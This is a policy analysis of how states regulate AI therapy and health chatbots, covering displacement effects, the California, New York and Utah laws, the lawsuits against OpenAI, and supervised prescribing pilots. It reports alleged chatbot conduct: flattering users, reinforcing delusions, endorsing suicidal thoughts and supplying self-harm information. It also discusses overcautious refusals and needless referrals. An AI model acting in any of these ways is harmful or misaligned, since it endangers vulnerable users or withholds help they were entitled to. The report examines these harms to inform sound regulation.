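The rule would therefore save about 0.4 lives a year. The calculation assumed that families who switched to driving would drive 300 extra miles per boarding, with sober drivers who had only 30 percent of the average risk per mile. Under those assumptions, the rule would increase deaths overall if more than 5.4 percent of families switched.

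The threshold depended on the researchers' assumptions. It rose to about 13 percent if the average drive was 200 miles, and fell to about 1 percent if these parents drove no more safely than the average American. The researchers thought it unlikely to exceed 15 percent.

They didn't estimate how many families would drive, which was the disputed figure. The FAA had estimated in 1995 that about 20 percent would, causing a net 82 extra deaths over ten years. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, thought the FAA's estimates of how many families would switch to driving were too high, and a committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics wrote that "no data support this argument". A threshold makes the dispute easier to handle because the two sides only have to agree on whether the figure is above 5 or 10 percent.

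The FAA later decided that requiring safety seats for infants would do more harm than good. *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) found that the seats could have prevented three infant deaths in 32 years, and none in the last 17. The FAA expected the rule to save at most one infant every 10 to 15 years. It also estimated that the cost of an average family's trip would rise by 45 percent, about 14 percent of families would drive instead, and 72 more people would die on the roads over ten years. On those figures, the break-even displacement is about 0.2 percent, or one family in 500. This is much lower than in the earlier study because the FAA expected the seats to save fewer lives and each diverted family to add more risk on the road.

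The 14 percent is an assumption. The FAA supposed that a third of families would drive on trips under 500 miles and 5 percent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Its evidence on prices came largely from competition among airlines, which may reveal little about how families choose between flying and driving. The FAA answered that the rule would still be bad even if its estimate were five times too high, and the arithmetic supports this. But the US didn't impose the rule, so nobody has observed how families would respond.

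The infant-seat case also shows that displacement can endanger people the rule didn't cover. A seat protects one baby, but a family that drives instead of flying endangers everyone in its car and people in other cars. In an editorial published with the 2003 study, Bishai (2003) contrasted identifiable tragedies in the air with a greater number of predictable car crashes. Harm from chatbots is likewise easier to identify than harm from a lack of help. If someone dies after talking to a therapy app, there may be a transcript and a company to sue, but there is usually neither when someone dies after finding no help.

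Newman and colleagues also mention an alternative that the FAA modelled in 1995 and found far better than a requirement. Airlines would let parents put the child in an empty seat next to them for free. That would protect some babies without giving any family a reason to drive.

### Electricians and electrocutions

Economists often cite electricians as proof that strict licensing can kill people. *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (Carroll and Gaston, 1981) compared American states and linked restrictive licensing to more deaths from electrocution. Living Economics, an economics education site, reports that the seven strictest states had up to ten times the national average of these deaths. The proposed explanation is that strict licensing leaves fewer electricians, who charge more, so people do their own wiring.

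The formula gives a reason to doubt that licensing explains a difference that large. Suppose licensing did nothing to improve electricians' work and pushed 30 percent of households into doing their own wiring. Deaths would rise tenfold only if doing it themselves was 31 times as deadly as hiring an electrician in an unlicensed market. Even if every household did its own wiring, the work would have to be ten times as deadly to produce that rise. Other differences between states probably account for much of the gap. Electrocutions are rare, so a few deaths can change a small state's rate a lot, and a state with many of them may tighten its licensing in response.

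A smaller effect is still plausible, and the same research offers some evidence of how it would work. According to Empower Mississippi's *Does occupational licensing protect the public?*, places with fewer plumbers had higher retail sales of plumbing supplies per house. Empower Mississippi campaigns against licensing, but the comparison is a clever way to look for displaced customers directly. The equivalent for a therapy ban would be a rise in emotional conversations on general chatbots in the states that passed one.

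Later research gives neither side much support. Data on American electricians from 1992 to 2007 showed no systematic effect of licensing on their own injuries or deaths, but didn't cover householders. In a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Cox and Foster concluded that well-designed licensing can protect health and safety, but that many restrictions don't appear to improve the quality of service. Svorny's *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* (1997) explained that average quality can fall if enough people turn to do-it-yourself remedies or the black market, and that no empirical study had tried to calculate the net gain from licensing. The earlier electrician study comes closer than most to doing so because it counts deaths among everybody, but it leaves out other effects of wiring quality, such as house fires.

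### The withdrawal of Bendectin

Bendectin combined an antihistamine, doxylamine, with vitamin B6 to treat nausea in pregnancy. It was the only drug the FDA had approved for this purpose when its manufacturer withdrew it from the American market in 1983, after lawsuits blamed it for birth defects. The FDA hadn't ordered the withdrawal. *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination* reports that the FDA found in 1983 and again in 1999 that the drug wasn't withdrawn for reasons of safety or effectiveness. The case is therefore evidence about liability as a cause of withdrawal, and about what happens afterward, more than about strict rules.

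After Bendectin disappeared, more pregnant women went to hospital with severe vomiting. *Maternal safety* reports a twofold increase, and *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* reports a threefold increase between 1983 and 1988. According to the second paper, there was no such rise in Canada, where doctors kept prescribing the drug. That makes a general change in pregnancies or medical fashion a less likely explanation, though American hospitals could have changed their admission practices for unrelated reasons. The second paper was written by people who run a helpline for women with this condition, so they had seen the consequences first-hand and were hardly neutral about them.

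American women had no approved alternative until April 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination under a new name after a randomised trial. If the drug was harmless to the foetus, the withdrawal prevented no birth defects, left thousands of women without treatment over thirty years, and put some of them in hospital.

Most of the evidence supports that reading, but some doubt remains. *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy*, a recent review, describes the combination as generally well tolerated, with a favourable safety record for the foetus. But it also reports a large Quebec study that linked use in the first three months to more major malformations, including spina bifida. This link doesn't prove that the drug caused them. But if it did, even a small increase would matter, because nausea affects up to 80 percent of pregnant women and a malformation is usually worse than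 a stay in hospital.

The evidence that the drug worked should also have been more public. In the 1970s, a trial at 14 American clinics enrolled 2,308 women and compared Bendectin's ingredients, alone and in combination, with a placebo. Nobody published the trial until Zhang and Persaud (2017) reported it in *8-Way Randomized Controlled Trial of Doxylamine, Pyridoxine and Dicyclomine*. An assessor in 1983 would have needed to weigh the drug's benefit against its risk, but could not have found this trial in a journal. Regulators could avoid the same problem with AI tools by asking firms to publish their trial data while the product is still on sale.

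### When strict entry rules help

The best-known success of a strict entry rule is the American response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA officer, blocked its sale because the manufacturer hadn't tested it adequately. The harm that did occur in the United States came through an exemption from the rule. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) recounts that the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research almost without supervision. Doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, and ten babies with deformities were born to women who had taken them in early pregnancy.

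Congress tightened the law in 1962 to require proof that a new drug works. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law's costs to patients exceeded its benefits. The number of new chemical compounds reaching the market had fallen from about 42 a year to 16. Peltzman tested the benefit indirectly. He reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped over their first four years as doctors learned which ones didn't work, but demand hardly dropped. He estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs, but cost $300 million to $400 million through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition.

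The FDA replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important ones had stayed about the same. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier trend, and he objected that the agency's idea of an important drug was subjective. Critics in the Senate had a stronger point about the method, which treats doctors' purchases as a sign of a drug's value even though doctors can prescribe a drug for years without learning that it doesn't work.

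At a 1973 hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman declined, saying that his argument depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson's demand was unfair in that respect, but Peltzman's answer also makes the loss very hard to check. The pharmacologist William Wardell instead compared the US with Britain, where some of the missing drugs were on sale, and concluded that the US had lost more than it gained by being cautious. The FDA took this evidence more seriously, and in 1974 one of its senior officials withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing. A regulator can make the same kind of comparison when an AI tool has been withdrawn in its own country but is still allowed in neighbouring ones.

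The most careful evidence in favour of strict rules comes from coronary stents, small tubes that hold the heart's arteries open. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied hospital purchases in the EU and the US from 2004 to 2013. Both required proof of safety, but the US also required proof that a stent worked, which usually meant a large trial. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both markets reached the US ten months later.

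In return, Americans got much better information. Companies had published a trial for 85 percent of the stents approved in the US, and those trials averaged 1,313 patients. For stents sold only in Europe, companies had published a trial for 20 percent, with an average of 280 patients per trial.

Grennan and Town then checked whether doctors used the extra information. While a stent was going through its American trial, European hospitals used it more, and their use became steadier. Stents without such a trial showed neither pattern, and hospitals seemed to learn almost nothing from everyday use. In Grennan and Town's model of the market, the best policy was to require trials about 16 or 17 months longer than Europe's, which is statistically indistinguishable from the US requirement. They estimated that Europe could have gained 3 to 7 percent in total benefit by requiring more testing. The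 gain falls by more than half once the model allows for what European doctors already learned from American trials.

The result depends on conditions that AI tools may not meet. The estimated gain nearly vanishes if stents vary half as much in quality, or if trials are only a fifth as informative. Doctors may learn little from a trial of a chatbot if the developer replaces the underlying model before the results come out. The study also measures the value of knowing how well a product works, not the effect of looser or stricter safety standards, and it measures benefits in money rather than lives.

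Patients who missed out on a stent also had better alternatives than people who lose a therapy app. An American whose doctor couldn't get one of the European models received another approved stent or a different treatment from the same doctor. Families avoiding an extra air fare could drive instead, and householders who couldn't afford an electrician could do the work themselves. Economists have found similar substitution in drug regulation. In work on the approval of COVID-19 vaccines, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, Casey Mulligan lists people turning to potentially harmful remedies outside the FDA's control as one of the harms of delay.

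A state that requires a large trial for every therapy app could get results like those for stents if people who lose one app switch to another that has passed its trial. Such results are less likely if many of those people turn to general chatbots instead.

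## Deciding what general-purpose tools should be required to do

Many people who lose a specialist app turn to a general chatbot, so a regulator can limit the harm from a withdrawal by setting requirements for general chatbots as well. The regulator first has to decide which tools the rule covers, based on what the maker claims, what the tool does, or how people use it.

### Claim, function or use

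The wordings below are illustrations and don't come from any actual law.

| Basis | Draft wording | Covers | Evidence a regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No provider may describe an AI system as a therapist, or as offering therapy, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. | Ash, as its maker advertised it, but not ChatGPT | Adverts, store listings and what the chatbot says about itself |
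| Function | A provider of an AI system that holds open-ended personal conversations must maintain a tested crisis protocol. | Ash, Earkick, ChatGPT and most other chatbots | Test conversations, which anyone can run |
| Use | If more than 50,000 people in the state use an AI system for mental health support in any month, its provider must pay for an independent safety test. | Large general assistants and the biggest specialists | Counts of users by topic, which only the provider holds |

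A claim-based rule is the easiest to enforce, because a screenshot can prove a breach, and it works well against bots with invented licence numbers. But it rewards developers for relabelling their products, as Earkick did, and it doesn't cover a general assistant that makes no such claim.

A function-based rule closes that loophole, but it is hard to draft narrowly. A rule covering anything that improves mental health would include self-help books, and one covering anything that answers questions about panic attacks would include search engines. Limiting the rule to tools that hold open-ended conversations would exclude the books, but perhaps not a search engine with a chat mode. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo against a chatbot bill, that the bill's definition would also cover homework tutors, shopping assistants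 and coding tools.

A use-based rule places the duty on the tools people actually use, but it is easy to miscount how many people use a tool for a given purpose. Suppose a general assistant has 5 million users in a state, and 2 percent of them, or 100,000, use it for mental health support. The provider's software correctly flags 95 percent of these people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 95,000 people correctly and 245,000 wrongly, for a total of 340,000, more than three times the true number. A provider that wants a low count could flag only users who mention therapy by name, count 30,000, and avoid the duty.

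Independent reviewers could instead read conversations from 2,000 randomly chosen users, with names removed. If 2 percent of those users were using the assistant for support, the true number in the state would probably be between 70,000 and 130,000, which is precise enough to tell whether a threshold of 50,000 applies. Regulators can also demand data. According to Steptoe, the Federal Trade Commission has sent compulsory orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions.

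These three approaches can be combined. A ban on false claims and a basic crisis duty are cheap enough to apply to every provider, and regulators can use usage figures to decide which providers need an expensive test.

### Crisis protocols and disclosure

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from 'unregulated' AI chatbots* reported. Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line or similar service, according to a California Assembly analysis. Operators must also tell users that they are talking to a chatbot if a reasonable person might think otherwise, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

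Whether such a law covers ChatGPT depends on how it defines a companion. New York's 2025 law applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, so the maker of a general assistant can argue that it didn't design its product to do that. California's test is whether the system is capable of meeting a user's social needs, which is harder for the maker to deny when people confide in the product every night.

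A developer can have a protocol that doesn't work. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, for example, disappeared when a suicidal patient's prompt also included normal blood test results. A regulator should therefore ask developers how their tools performed when tested on messages that include irrelevant details, as real ones do.

### California's assessments and audits

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents are suing OpenAI. Developers must assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Parents must also receive an alert when a child disables safety settings (Scribner, 2026, *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*).

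The audits will not start soon. In a version of the California Legislature's *SB 1119* that predates its final amendments, assessments of each new or substantially modified chatbot were to begin in July 2027. Another early version gave the attorney general until January 2028 to write rules for auditors, according to California Legislature papers.

This approach could produce evidence that outsiders can't get, such as how a model performed in tests before release. But an auditor may end up checking paperwork. An early text defined the audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes and systems needed for compliance. A firm could have all of those and still sell a chatbot that fails to detect that a user is in crisis.

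The law is about children, but most people who lose a therapy app are adults. CalChamber (2026), leading a coalition of industry groups, objected that some of the bill's duties applied to undefined "users" and so appeared to cover adults too. The coalition was right to ask for clarity, but for someone worried about displaced adults, the better fix would be to state explicitly that the crisis duties protect everyone.

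### New York's twelve banned features

New York took a different approach in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and that takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That plainly includes ChatGPT. The exemptions for customer service and for research or technical help apply only if the tool can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant doesn't qualify.

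The law bars operators from offering minors twelve unsafe features, including posing as human, flattery, encouraging secrecy and facilitating self-harm. Operators may offer these features to adults only after checking their age, and they can't accept a user's own word for it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

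Two of the features affect therapy. A chatbot may not imply that it has a professional relationship with a minor. This applies equally to Ash and ChatGPT, whatever their makers call them. A chatbot also may not use information about a minor's mental or physical health from a previous session, or from more than twelve hours earlier. That protects privacy and makes dependence less likely. But if a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday about a plan to hurt herself, and on Wednesday asks how many painkillers are in a packet, the chatbot should connect the two, and the text has no safety exception that would let it. The rule could also hamper a school product such as Alongside, which alerts staff when a pupil's conversations become risky.

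Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can write rules under the law and could use them to add the missing exception and define flattery.

### Chatbots that give professional advice

Another New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The owner would be liable even if users were told that the chatbot isn't human. A Senate committee passed the bill at its first meeting of 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The Business Council still described it as a proposal in a memo from the first half of the year.

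The governor vetoed California's attempt. *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reported that Senator Steve Padilla wanted to let AI support clinicians and do administrative work but not practise psychotherapy.

One advantage of a rule on professional advice is that companies can't get around it with disclaimers. The problem is that licensing laws bar unlicensed people from certain jobs, and users ask a general assistant to do parts of all of them. If "substantive advice" includes telling someone with chest pain to go to hospital, the safest answer for the patient could be risky for the company.

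### Suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

Lawsuits can target general-purpose tools without any new statute. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively called ChatGPT safe when it was allegedly harmful, including by giving dangerous medical advice. The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI said it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

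A deception suit has the same weakness as a claim-based rule. If the states win only on what OpenAI said about safety, the company can say less about it and leave ChatGPT's answers as they are. The states' demand for orders to change the product is therefore more important.

The private suits in California concern ChatGPT's design. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegation that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. In another case, Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's claim that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

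K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that the Raine family's case raises the question of whether signals from OpenAI's monitoring should have changed how ChatGPT behaved. The question is fair, but asking it in court could give companies a reason to monitor less, since a firm that doesn't monitor has fewer signals to explain. A legal duty to monitor for crises would remove that advantage.

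| Action | Basis | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated private suits against OpenAI, California | Product liability | A judge coordinated twelve cases in February 2026; lawyers filed four more in October and expect them to join |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Mainly consumer protection | Filed on 14 October 2026 |
| Texas against OpenAI | Consumer protection | Filed on 23 October 2026 |
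| Florida against OpenAI | Consumer protection | Filed in June 2026; back in state court since September, with an injunction request pending |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI | Medical licensing | Filed in May 2026; the state is seeking a preliminary injunction |
| Private suits against Character.AI and Google | Harm to minors | The companies settled several by early 2026 |

MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the judge had put the California cases on hold until a trial judge took over. No ruling on the main claims appears to have followed.

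Florida's case could have the quickest effect. A federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Attorney General James Uthmeier then asked a court in Highlands County on 28 September for a temporary injunction. Florida wants to bar minors from ChatGPT, reduce its human-like features, and block new OpenAI models that lack safeguards approved by a third party. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

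Liability also has limits as a substitute for rules. It comes after somebody has been hurt, and a settlement leaves the law unclear for other companies. Even a firm with millions of users may be unable to pay, as the bankruptcy of Character.AI's owner shows.

### Whether general tools would refuse or leave

The Business Council predicted that an earlier draft of New York's law would lead developers to restrict access to AI services in the state. That draft let individuals sue and, in the Council's reading, made model developers responsible for other companies' products. The final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. It still defines a "responsible party", but none of its duties use the term. Scribner suggested that OpenAI might similarly stop offering some services in Florida if the state wins its injunction.

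These are forecasts. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have withdrawn a general-purpose assistant from an American state because of a chatbot law, although New York's law, the broadest, had not yet taken effect. The closest precedents abroad are OpenAI's temporary block on ChatGPT in Italy and the delayed launch of ChatGPT Health in Europe.

Companies have been more willing to restrict a group of users than to leave a large state. In November 2025, after lawsuits and questions from regulators, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI moved minors to a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, when it launched in August 2026. This is as their incentives would suggest, since leaving a large state means giving up all the revenue from it, while blocking teenagers or declining certain questions costs much less.

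Refusals are therefore the more realistic danger, and there is little evidence about them. Before most of these laws existed, Reis tested how general models answer patients. A researcher could ask the same health questions from accounts in New York and New Jersey before and after 1 January. Some of the accounts should belong to teenagers, since the law mainly changes what teenagers may receive.

A law that penalises only bad answers makes refusing to answer the safe choice for the company. A legislature can also avoid this by requiring the provider to test whether people in danger get useful help, since a blank refusal would fail that test.

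### A tool with many uses, and firms of different sizes

A diabetes app can be tested for its stated purpose. But a general assistant has thousands of uses, and no regulator could require a clinical trial for each one, let alone new trials whenever the model changes. This is a good reason not to regulate ChatGPT fully as a medical device, but a much weaker reason to reject duties for a few situations that are dangerous whatever the product is for, such as when a user describes a suicide plan or a delusion.

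Another worry is that equal duties favour large firms. The American Innovators Network told California legislators that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, and the law's origins suggest it has a point. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, then paused it after criticism from child safety groups and others. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework, according to another California Assembly analysis. OpenAI presumably expected to be able to afford the risk assessments and audits it helped to propose.

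Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because there are more than 100 companion apps by one estimate, and an obscure one can be as dangerous as a famous one. It would be better to base exemptions on the cost of each duty. An audit has a fixed cost that can drive a specialist firm with few users out of the market, while a crisis protocol built from shared, free software costs far less. A state could require the protocol of every firm and audits only of firms above a certain number of users, or it could pay for small firms' audits itself.

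### Redrafting a therapy ban

The maker of a general assistant can answer the Illinois ban by saying that it doesn't offer therapy. A redraft could regulate the conversation instead:

1. A provider may not allow an AI system to conduct a therapeutic exchange with a person in this state unless a licensed professional supervises it.
2. A therapeutic exchange is one in which the system responds to a person's own distress or mental health symptoms and, in at least five replies within 30 days, uses that person's earlier answers to guide them through a technique for changing their thoughts, feelings or behaviour.
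3. It does not include giving factual information, or helping a person in danger to reach emergency or human help and talking with them until they do.
4. The name of the product, its stated purpose and any disclaimer make no difference.
5. A provider that takes reasonable, independently tested steps to detect and prevent such exchanges is not liable for one that it misses.

The fifth clause is there because no provider of a general assistant can catch every case.

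| Conversation | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone asks for the symptoms of panic disorder | Outside: factual information |
| A student asks twenty questions about cognitive behavioural therapy for an essay | Outside: no distress of their own |
| Someone in a panic asks for a breathing exercise and gets one | Outside: too short |
| A man discusses his divorce every night for two weeks, and the assistant has him write down his worst thoughts and test them | Covered |
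| A woman complains about her boss for an hour, and the assistant sympathises | Outside: no technique |
| A chatbot version of a self-help workbook chooses each exercise from the reader's answers about her anxiety | Covered, although the printed book is not |
| A novelist has the assistant play therapist to an invented patient | Outside, but a user could describe his own troubles as a character's |
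| A suicidal user gets a crisis line number, and the assistant keeps talking until help arrives | Outside: clause 3 |

The draft passes the basic test because it covers the man with the divorce but not the question about symptoms. The sympathetic hour is more troubling. Much of the harm alleged in the California suits came from chatbots that agreed with people, and agreeing with someone is not a therapeutic technique. Extending clause 2 to sympathy would cover many of the conversations people have with an assistant about a bad day. Duties covering crises and delusions would address the harm from agreement better than a therapy ban.

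A company could also stay under five replies by making each one longer. Replacing the number with "sustained" would prevent that but leave firms unsure what qualifies. The 30-day period also requires the provider to remember what people said about their mental health, which New York forbids for minors. The two laws would therefore conflict unless each allowed such records for safety checks.

The ban would most affect people who have already lost an app. A former Ash user can still use ChatGPT under the present Illinois law, but she would lose that too under the redraft, and some people like her would end up with no help. A legislature that isn't confident that therapeutic conversations with ChatGPT are worse than no help could keep the definition in clause 2 and replace the ban in clause 1. The new clause could require any provider that allows these conversations to test its crisis responses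 and report serious incidents, or it could permit them under staged authorisation, which starts narrow and widens as evidence accumulates.

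## Setting requirements for entry, and duties on firms that leave

Duties on general chatbots protect people after a specialist app is withdrawn. A regulator can also give careful specialists a realistic way into the market, so that fewer leave. It can require firms that do leave to look after their users.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company and one product, initially for up to 12 months, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The main aim is to learn whether the rule should change, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office signed its first clinical agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written.

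The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription. A patient proves their identity and photographs their pill bottle or its label. The software looks for a newer prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

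Doctors check every decision at first, then fewer as results accumulate. The table compares Doctronic's terms with those of two later pilots, Legion Health and Nolla Health. The Legion Health terms come from a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, and the Nolla Health terms come from the office's answers. A "hard stop" is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the software to block the request or hand it to a person.

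| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 common medicines | Renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes skin treatments |
| Approval before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | Every prescription at first, by two doctors |
| Condition for moving on | The office's approval | Over 98% agreement with doctors | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
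| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly samples | At least 10% each month |

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla's service, which starts at $4.99 a month, is the first Utah pilot to write new prescriptions and that doctors review its work in three stages. The office says a pilot of this kind can apply to leave the first stage only after meeting its conditions across hundreds of cases.

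Doctronic's supervision was due to loosen after 250 patients in total. The state changed this to 250 prescriptions in each medication group. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets would show little about antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

The companies accept more accountability than a wellness app does. Each must carry insurance against harm from the AI, and every prescription must bear a licensed doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of use. If a serious adverse event occurs in a pilot like Nolla's, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to checking every prescription.

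### What a few hundred supervised cases can show

In its first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved the renewal 97 percent of the time. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review.

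An agreement rate of 91 percent would fail both Legion's test and Nolla's. Doctronic's agreement lists the rate as a benchmark but sets no pass mark, so the state must decide what is good enough after seeing the results. But a higher pass mark isn't automatically safer. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors agree only about nine times in ten, software can reach 98 percent only on easier cases or with reviewers who tend to defer to it.

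The type of disagreement matters more than the rate. Legion's threshold allows four disagreements in 250 cases, which could be four needless referrals or four dangerous renewals. Nolla's ban on missed hard stops is better here because it targets the errors most likely to hurt someone.

Small samples also miss rare errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewal in 1,250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.24 percent, or 240 per 100,000 renewals. The monthly samples therefore need to continue for as long as the product is on sale, and the state should choose some cases at random and others because they look risky.

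Doctronic's software referred the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor. Reviewers thought 31 percent of those referrals, or about 9 percent of all requests, were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The change may be justified, but the doctors would not have checked the tuned software, so the count should restart for the medicines the change affects.

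About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they attacked the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits but planned to measure them in later phases. The pilot has thus produced some evidence that supervised renewals are safe, but almost none that they help patients take their medicine more reliably.

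### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps getting renewals without a proper assessment can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Board also said it learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

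The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases, when the software will send renewals to pharmacies by itself. Accounts of the next phase's checks also differ. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare described a 10 percent sample.

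The dispute led the board and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to form a joint working group that comments on new proposals. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office examined whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health records, and the slides for the board list better record requirements among the changes to the pilot. A state copying Utah could involve its medical board before signing anything, which would take a few more weeks but might avoid a public dispute.

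A state can waive only its own rules, so federal law is a harder problem. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. A company that relies on that signal could lose its product if the agency changed its mind.

### Staged entry for a therapy app

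Staged authorisation could help small specialists because much of its cost grows with use. If a doctor's review cost $25, the 1,250 reviews in a pilot like Legion's would cost about $31,000. The $2 million evaluation in the earlier worked example would have made the same kind of firm withdraw. Insurance, audits and monthly reports add to the cost, but a company can start with few patients and stop early if the results are poor.

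Therapy is harder to introduce in stages than prescribing, because a chatbot has to answer while the user is there, whereas a pharmacy can wait for a doctor to approve a renewal. A state could instead begin with a few hundred adults with mild symptoms, have clinicians read their conversations within a day, and keep someone on call for emergencies. The Therabot trial and the school service Sonar both relied on staff in a similar way.

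Even then, few emergencies would occur during the pilot. If one user in 100 had a crisis during the first stage, there would be only two or three cases among 250 users, too few to judge the app's response. The state would also have to test the app on several hundred conversations written by clinicians, with the confusing details that real people mention.

Utah has a simpler route for therapy chatbots. Under a 2025 law, developers have a defence against some claims of unlicensed practice if they file a written safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must cover matters including testing and how licensed therapists are involved. This costs far less than a supervised pilot, but the policy is only a record of what the company has promised to do, so the state would still need to test the chatbot.

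### Britain's L plates and the AI Airlock

The UK may adopt staged authorisation nationally. On 10 September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government, published its recommendations for a new framework, 44 in all according to pharmaphorum's *UK review recommends 'L plates' for new healthcare AIs* (2026). One would let the health service use new AI tools under tight controls until they prove safe in practice, much as learner drivers in Britain display L plates and drive under supervision. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a quicker way to remove tools that become unsafe, and tougher penalties for developers whose tools cause problems.

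The government accepted all 44 recommendations in early October. But on staged authorisation it committed only to "exploring" new pathways, as pharmaphorum's *UK backs all health AI proposals in commission report* (2026) reported. A draft plan is due by the end of 2026 and a full one by spring 2027, so developers can't yet apply for staged authorisation.

The commission's principle that healthcare professionals must always make the final clinical judgement could limit who benefits. It suits a hospital tool that flags possible tumours for a radiologist, but not an app like Ash, which talks to people without a professional present and might therefore never get past the learner stage. Pharmaphorum's summary of the recommendations mentions no duties for general-purpose chatbots, and a scheme that runs through the health service would not cover someone who types symptoms into ChatGPT at home.

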